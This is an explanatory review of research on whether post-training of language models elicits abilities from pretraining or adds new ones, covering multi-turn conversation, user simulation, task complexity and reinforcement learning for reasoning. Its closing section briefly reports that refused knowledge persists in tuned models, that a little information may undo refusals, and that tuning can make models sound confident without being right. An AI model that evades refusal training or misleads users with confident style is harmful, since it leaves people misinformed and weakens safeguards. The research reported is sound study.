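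That database result is a little suspicious, because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on those conversations even though they differ considerably in strength. Something in the dialogues or the scoring may be limiting their scores. For instance, the researchers scored only the model's last reply, whereas Laban and Hayashi ended a conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer.

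Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it. For example, a user who is buying 4 bags suggests 2, then decides to keep 4. The correct answer stays the same, but average accuracy dropped a further 8.1 points, to 47.4%. When the user accepted the change, accuracy was 49.9%. Many of the new errors contained the number or name that no longer applied. Dokme and Heck found something similar inside tuned models, where an old value continues to influence the output after a correction.

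Much of this confusion occurs even without multiple turns. When the researchers put the task, the suggestion and the rejection into one message, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, almost as much as in conversation. Asking two clarifying questions about a requirement, without proposing any change, also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points in conversation. Models seem to have trouble with text that mentions a requirement without imposing it, and conversations contain a lot of such text.

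Models show a similar decline in real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of questions from real patients, GPT-5's average grade falls from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's falls from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence than the split instructions, where the task stays the same, because patients' later questions may be harder to answer.

### Predicting what the person says next

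Tuning makes models clearly worse at one conversational task, which is writing the human's messages. Developers use models this way to simulate users, like the one in Laban and Hayashi's experiment. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions at writing a human's next message. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of people's chats with AI models, and two sets of dialogues between people about travel or local bookings.

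The base models received the transcript so far, ending with the human's label, and continued it. The tuned models also received an instruction to continue as the user. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted what the person had really written, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the next message. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely options. They also calculated MAUVE, which compares a whole set of generated messages with the set of real ones. It approaches 1 when the two sets are hard to tell apart. For the Reddit conversations:

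| Model | Perplexity of human text, base | Perplexity of human text, tuned | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 0.965 | 0.695 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 0.967 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 0.955 | 0.777 |

Tuning made every model worse at predicting what people write, though by very different amounts. It also made most of them assign much higher probability to their own writing. The perplexity that Qwen2.5-14B assigned to its own Reddit messages fell from 16.5 to 2.8 after tuning. When each version generated eight messages for each Reddit conversation, the base version produced the equivalent of 6.4 distinct ones and the tuned version 4.1.

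In the travel dialogues, the tuned models playing the user revealed their preferences too early. Each simulated user had a private list of preferences, such as wanting outdoor seating because of COVID. The assistant opened one conversation by asking how the user was doing. The real person said they were alright and thanked the assistant, and a base model replied in much the same way. The tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seats.

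An automatic annotator found an average of 0.9 preferences in each human message, 0.9 to 1.2 in each base model message and 2.8 to 6.6 in each tuned model message. Some of the difference comes from wording, because the tuned models copied phrases from the list, which the annotator detected more easily. But wording doesn't fully explain the example above. People reveal their requirements gradually, and chat models have trouble with this when they are the assistant.

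The results aren't uniform. On MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which people look for restaurants and attractions in Cambridge, the two tuned Qwen2.5 models did about as well as their base versions, or better, at reproducing when people ask, inform or say goodbye. The tuned models also received only a short instruction and might do better with a longer prompt. And the two collections of AI chats are public, so the newer base models could have been pretrained on some of them. None of this is likely to explain the whole pattern on Reddit, where the base model did better in all six pairs with reported results.

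### Why a good assistant is a poor mimic

Kang and colleagues explain the loss by treating human messages as a mixture:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\; p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Here $u$ is the next message, $c$ is the conversation, and $z$ is everything about the speaker that the transcript doesn't state, such as their mood, beliefs and aims. A model that predicts text has to spread probability over everyone who could plausibly be speaking. As the conversation reveals more about one person, $p(z \mid c)$ narrows and the predictions become more specific.

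An assistant, by contrast, should answer everyone in the same dependable voice and give much the same answer when asked again. Tuning therefore narrows $p(z \mid c)$ to a single helpful character before the conversation begins. This is the default character that Lu and colleagues located along their Assistant Axis.

Imitating speakers and being an assistant also have different standards of success. Someone on Reddit who has just been told that their favourite video-game character takes no skill to play might argue, change the subject, make a joke or admit that they aren't very good. A model that imitates speakers well should produce each of these responses about as often as people do, spelling mistakes included. But an assistant that was sulky or evasive one time in five would be a bad assistant. So a drop in MAUVE doesn't mean that a chat model has become worse at tracking what the user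 said or answering follow-ups.

Base models can reproduce patterns of conversation that chat models no longer readily produce. Their messages are already close to real ones in content and variety, and reflect the fact that people seldom answer "how are you?" with a list of requirements. This is reasonable evidence that pretraining teaches a model how people talk to each other. But writing a plausible next message is easier than keeping up one side of a long conversation. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes wander off the subject and can lose track of what the person they are playing wants.

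To get around this, the researchers had a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose one without changing it. On MultiWOZ, a Mistral base model with a tuned Qwen3 as its selector came closest of all the systems to the human pattern of requests and replies. On the Reddit conversations, its messages were nearly as varied as a base model's. The tuned model could recognise a fitting human reply even though it was bad at writing one. Other pairings were less successful, and a Qwen3 base model with the same selector scored lower on MAUVE for MultiWOZ than it did alone.

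### Training on whole conversations

If chat models do badly in long conversations because their tuning data contain so few, adding more should help. Graf and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B. They took single requests from its existing tuning data and had GPT-4.1 write earlier messages the user might have sent, either paraphrases of the request or questions on related topics. They put these before the original request to make conversations with two to eight user messages, then had chat models write the replies. GPT-4.1 wrote the earlier messages without seeing any replies, which makes the method cheap. For some runs they added "self-talk", in which a model plays a user who corrects an instruction, asks about an answer or builds on it.

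In the table below, the two middle columns are win rates against GPT-4's single-turn answers, and IFEval is the test of checkable constraints that Huang and colleagues also used:

| Training | Wins against own single-turn answers | Wins against GPT-4, with history | Wins against GPT-4, no history | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.1% | 10.0% | 23.9% | 81.3 |
| Plus 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9% | 24.1% | 25.1% | 76.7 |
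| Preference tuning on single turns | 35.0% | 37.4% | 42.8% | 82.6 |
| Preference tuning plus 20,000 conversations (stacked and self-talk) | 44.2% | 43.4% | 44.7% | 82.8 |

After training on 10,000 extra conversations, the fine-tuned model did almost as well with a conversation history as without one. Its scores fell on IFEval and on a test of general knowledge, but preference tuning on conversations avoided both drops. Preference tuning on single requests alone also reduced the drop in score caused by a history, from 13.9 points to 5.4, which is a larger benefit than Bai and colleagues found in their three pairs.

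These gains seem to come mostly from models learning to keep answering fully after several exchanges. GPT-4.1 wrote the stacked messages without seeing the replies, so a model can learn little from these examples about how to interpret a message that depends on an earlier answer. Replacing some of the stacked conversations with self-talk, where the messages do depend on the replies, gave slightly worse results in fine-tuning. However, the test contains only requests that make sense by themselves, so it could not have detected better handling of messages that depend on earlier answers.

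Training a model to imitate itself is a stricter test of whether tuning adds new skills or changes habits. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used two copies of the same chat model. The teacher copy sees the whole task in a single message, while the student copy gets the same information over several turns and is trained to respond as the teacher would. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from four families reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Like Askell and colleagues' context distillation, the method uses no stronger model, so the models must already have been able to solve the tasks, and training taught them to use that ability when the details came over several turns.

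The team that studied rejected suggestions built a similar method. The student writes its own final answer $\hat{y}$ after the dialogue $H$, and at each token training reduces the difference between the two copies' predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \text{JS}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid H, \hat{y}_{<t}),\; p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, \hat{y}_{<t})\big),$$

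where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical. The teacher's prompt $c$ is a complete statement of the task as it stands after the user's decision. If the user rejected the change, $c$ describes the original task, and if the user accepted it, $c$ describes the revised one. Chen and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four open models.

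The case for habit is weaker here. The teacher is still the same model, but it is given the requirements in force instead of having to work them out. Over many dialogues, this could teach the student to separate accepted changes from rejected ones, a distinction the models got wrong at times even within one message. The training and test dialogues also share the same four subjects and the same way of inserting a suggestion, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Asking the original model to list the current requirements before it answers would help distinguish these explanations. If its lists were usually right but its answers wrong, the model could already identify what the user wanted, and training had mainly taught it to act on that.

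## Whether alignment tuning elicits abilities or adds them

In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 tuned on example answers and human preferences. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that this tuning can be thought of as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argues that the tuning had little scope to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining.

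This reason is weaker than it looks, because 2% of a pretraining corpus can be a lot of text. LLaMA-13B was trained on a trillion tokens, so 2% would be 20 billion, over fifty times as many as Zheng and colleagues used to fine-tune it into Vicuna.

OpenAI's human evaluations are better evidence. Its annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge, so tuning must have changed how it used the knowledge it had. Tuning alone lowered some scores on academic language tests, and OpenAI had to mix in some of GPT-3's original training data to keep them roughly level. People can evidently strongly prefer a tuned model even if it scores no better on standard tests. But they also preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions,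 so that prompt didn't bring out everything that tuning did.

### Scores that keep rising with more tuning

If tuning only brings out existing abilities, one might expect a few examples to be enough and further ones to add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with objective scores. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples of maths, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps to answer. The scores approximately followed a power law,

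$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, doubling the examples would multiply the score by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15. Gains shrink under such a law, but they don't stop.

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on the maths and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as more examples were added.

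They then compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, using the same judging prompt as Zhou and colleagues:

| Test | Correct, LIMA version | Correct, task version | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
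| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that was wrong 85% of the time. It may have marked down the task version's answers for their bare format, a series of sub-questions followed by hash signs and a number. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any judge's grades for conversation, including those that favour prompted base models.

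Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning helps a model use new information. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and tuned one copy of the model on multi-step questions about other things. With the relevant event in the prompt, this copy answered 71% of the two-step questions about the news correctly, compared with 34% for the base model. Tracking a conversation depends largely on using information from earlier in the text, so this looks like a relevant skill that tuning added. However, tuning the base model on LIMA's examples, which weren't designed to teach multi-step reasoning, also raised its score from 34% to 48%. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the base model not having been tuned to answer questions at all.

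These experiments don't directly contradict the claim about conversation. One training set contains dialogues whose instructions get harder with each turn, but the researchers tested the resulting models only on single requests. They also accept that the hypothesis may hold for style and format, and they describe chatbot-style tests as needing mostly cosmetic changes. That description fits greetings and numbered lists, but it fits poorly with the 39% drop that Laban and Hayashi found when a request was split across several messages, since the models had to combine facts from those messages.

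Lambert, whose book on reinforcement learning is another source of criticism, takes a middle position in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects. He thinks that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour in the base model, but rejects the word "superficial". His comparison is with Formula 1, where a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine and then makes the car much faster through work on its aerodynamics. Between two versions of AI2's OLMoE Instruct, his team raised the average score from 35 to 48 without touching most of the pretraining. (That may include gains from mid-training, which counts as pretraining here.)

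Lambert's main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can achieve more than supervised fine-tuning on millions of worked examples. He infers that the behaviour must have been latent in the base model. This argument resembles the one from small amounts of fine-tuning data and shares its weakness. It is weakened further because a few thousand problems can produce a great many attempts for the model to learn from. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and finds it safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data.

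### Task complexity

The two sides partly disagree because the superficial alignment hypothesis has lacked a precise definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information one has to add to a model before it can do a task. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score:

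$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

They define $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ the same way, except that the program can use a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length. A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would have to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If it can use a pretrained model, it may need to contain little more than a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small.

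No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers wrote many programs and kept the best for each length. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and others contained the weights of a small add-on to the model. They compressed the text with the model itself, so that each token takes about

$$-\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

bits. This is the pretraining loss for that token, measured in bits. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to a program's length.

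Vergara-Browne and colleagues mainly used the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and two Olmo 3 models, each taken after the main stage of pretraining but before mid-training. The instructions that AI2 adds during Olmo 3's mid-training therefore can't explain the results, though chatbot text from the web still might.

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo model's score to 72.2%. The Python script for prompting accounts for 3,704 of those bits. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints, the models' best scores required much larger programs of slightly over ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

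The researchers also compared the smaller Olmo model at different stages of training. With random weights, its best maths score was 1.1% across all the programs they tried. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved the score. This suggests that post-training shortens the program needed to reach a high score that pretraining had already made possible.

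This means the hypothesis can be true for one score and false for a higher one, so both sides are partly right. Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and Lin and colleagues' prompt are both ways of writing a short program, so their results support the same claim. The critics are right that performance keeps improving with more data, because the last few points can require far more information than the first fifty. For example, the largest Olmo model reached 78.4% on maths with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

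Each program length is only an upper limit, because a shorter program may exist. Post-training for these models included training data for both the maths test and IFEval, which probably exaggerates the change between pretraining and the finished model. For SmolLM3, getting the best maths score from the pretrained model took a program of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, roughly the size of the model's three billion weights at 16 bits each. A program that contains a whole new set of weights doesn't need the old ones, so this result doesn't show what abilities the pretrained model already had.

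The researchers decline to set a length below which tuning counts as superficial, and any choice would be hard to defend. As English text, 150 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, and people learn new skills from shorter books. A short program shows that most of the information came from pretraining, but not whether the rest elicited an existing ability or added a new one.

### How much information URIAL contains

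None of the tasks in that study involves a conversation, but it's easy to work out a limit for URIAL. The prompt has 1,011 tokens, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000. If every token were equally likely, the prompt would contain

$$1{,}011 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15{,}130 \text{ bits},$$

or about 1.9 kilobytes. The real figure is lower because much of the prompt is ordinary English. At an average of 3 bits per token, for instance, it would be about 3,000 bits. A script to run the model adds a few thousand more.

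With the URIAL prompt, Llama-2-7B scores 3.91 on MT-Bench's follow-up questions. Given the model, reaching that score needs less than about 19,000 bits of additional information, even counting a script as long as the one Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for prompting. That is far too little to hold the vocabulary of English, the facts in the answers and how people use words like "it" to refer back to something. Nearly all the information needed to converse at this level must therefore come from pretraining.

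Llama-2-7B-chat scores 5.91, and the calculation gives no limit for that score because URIAL doesn't reach it. The missing two points could take another kilobyte or many megabytes. The same arithmetic gives a ceiling for two sets of tuning data used with the first LLaMA, which also has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary:

| Text added to the base model | Tokens | Most information it can contain |
|---|---|---|
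| URIAL | 1,011 | 1.9 kilobytes |
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 750,000 | 1.4 megabytes |
| Vicuna's conversations | 370 million | 690 megabytes |

The upper limit for Vicuna is more than 300,000 times URIAL's, but it's very loose because thousands of conversations teach much the same things. A little more information of the right kind may help a lot, as Zhao and colleagues' two-turn demonstrations did for Llama-3.1-8B. Running the task-complexity experiment on follow-up questions would show how quickly the amount of information needed rises after that.

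### When both words fit the same result

Suppose a base model gives a good reply 60% of the time at every turn, and tuning raises this to 95%. If the turns are independent, the chance of getting through ten turns without a bad reply is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\% \quad\text{before tuning, and}\quad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\% \quad\text{after it.}$$

Whether tuning elicited the ability or added it depends on what counts as having the ability. If the model only has to be capable of holding the conversation, the base model qualifies, since in 256 attempts it would complete at least one faultless conversation about 79% of the time. If the model has to be more likely than not to reply well to a single message, the base model also qualifies, though not by much. But if it has to give ten good replies in a row, the base model almost always fails and the tuned one usually succeeds, so it would be natural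 to say that tuning added something.

Real conversations are probably harder for the base model than this example, because a bad reply stays in the history and makes the next one worse. Similarly, the chat models in Laban and Hayashi's study lost much more reliability than aptitude over several turns.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to separate the two by what a model can produce in practice. Testing whether a model could ever produce a reply is too weak, because a model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability. They call the replies a model can reach within a realistic number of attempts its accessible support. They count tuning as elicitation if it makes those replies more likely, and as creation if it brings new replies within reach.

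They show how elicitation can still produce a dramatic change. In preference tuning by reinforcement learning, developers often reward good replies while penalising the model for moving far from its original predictions. The best solution makes the relative probability of two replies, $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $q$ is the model after it, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a proper revision of an essay is a hundred times less likely than a repetition of the first draft. The first term on the right is then about $-4.6$, so the revision becomes the more likely reply once its reward advantage is greater than $4.6\beta$. The user sees a model that suddenly revises essays, though it could occasionally do so before.

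Li and Liu reject the idea that supervised fine-tuning always imitates and reinforcement learning always discovers. Fine-tuning can introduce replies that the base model would practically never write, if the examples come from people or a stronger model. They expect much of instruction-following and style to be elicited, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't test this on conversation. Their definition also doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets. The base model in the ten-turn example has the ability if it is allowed 256 attempts, but not if it is allowed only one. One attempt seems fairer for a chat model, because users don't repeat a conversation 256 times and choose the best version.

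### The same argument about reasoning

Researchers have argued over almost the same question for reasoning, and have tested it by giving models many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used problems with checkable answers to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

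The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of solutions it can produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend what the model could solve.

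Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reply that reinforcement learning fails on the hardest problems for a mechanical reason. A common method scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The researchers therefore picked 20 problems in each of three rounds that the model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of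 9.8 points over the starting models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5.

This reply is weaker than it appears because the teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found could add abilities. At least three of the five starting models had also been through some tuning, including two with "Instruct" in their names.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) answer the question more directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in the pretraining data. They pretrained the models on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, and reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that the models could solve in 128 attempts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which were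 just out of reach, raised the share of harder problems they could solve by up to 42 percentage points. Reinforcement learning still depended on what the models had learned in pretraining. They could transfer their skill to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school, if about 1% of the pretraining data came from that setting, but not if only 0.1% did. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning builds complex skills only in models that already have the component skills.

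This may also apply to conversation. Pretraining text contains many follow-up questions and answers, so tuning should mostly make that behaviour more reliable. It may contain far fewer examples of people clarifying an ambiguous request before helping, so tuning might add more of that ability. This would fit the low scores of some chat models at asking for clarification.

But the answer for reasoning may not apply to conversation. One success in 256 attempts at a maths problem is easy to recognise and reward because the answer can be checked. Conversational replies usually can't be checked this way, and whether a reply was good may only become clear a few messages later. Yue and colleagues also studied models that learn from their own attempts, whereas developers usually begin chat tuning with answers written by people or by other chat models. That is closer to distillation, the method that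 did add abilities.

Researchers could still use the test by sampling many replies from a base model and its chat version at the same point in a conversation, then having people check which replies handle the follow-up properly. If the base model produced almost no good replies among 256, it would be hard to argue that tuning had only made good replies more likely.

### What this means for alignment

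If tuning mostly elicits what pretraining taught, developers should be able to learn much about an assistant from its base model. They could look for unwanted abilities or habits before tuning begins. But a low score on a simple test would be weak evidence that an ability is absent, since URIAL's effect on single requests shows how much a base model can fail to display without the right prompt. A tuned model may also retain what it declines to show. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that information tuned models refuse to give often persists from the base model and may still influence their other answers.

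Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) applies a similar idea to character. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of people and characters, and tuning then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. People could therefore predict much of what a chat model does by asking what that sort of character would do. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that the direction for a chat model's usual character also makes base models describe therapists and consultants. They also observed chat models drifting from that character in long emotional conversations, which supports the view if the models drift because a different character now fits the text better.

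One objection is that tuning can reward behaviour that belongs to no character in the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours whatever gets the right answer, and a model may learn tricks that don't reflect its personality. Tuning also sometimes seems to change more than which character the model plays, since Vicuna appears to refuse requests by a different internal mechanism from the LLaMA model it came from. The theory is also hard to test because "refines" doesn't specify how large the change is. The base model would remain a good guide to the assistant after a small refinement, but might not after a large one.

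Tuning can matter a great deal for safety even if it adds no abilities. OpenAI noted in 2022 that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse, so it has to learn to refuse some instructions. A chat model that writes something dangerous whenever someone asks is a greater risk than a base model that does so occasionally, though the two may have the same abilities. If a small amount of information can make a model refuse, a small amount may also be enough to undo the refusals. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure of task complexity to estimate how much easier a harmful task becomes when a model's weights are released.

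People use style to judge whether to trust an answer. In the maths test, GPT-4o preferred the chattier model's answers 84.4% of the time, although few of them were right. A person who can't check the arithmetic might well make the same choice. Tuning that makes a model sound confident and helpful without making it better at the task can therefore leave its users worse off.
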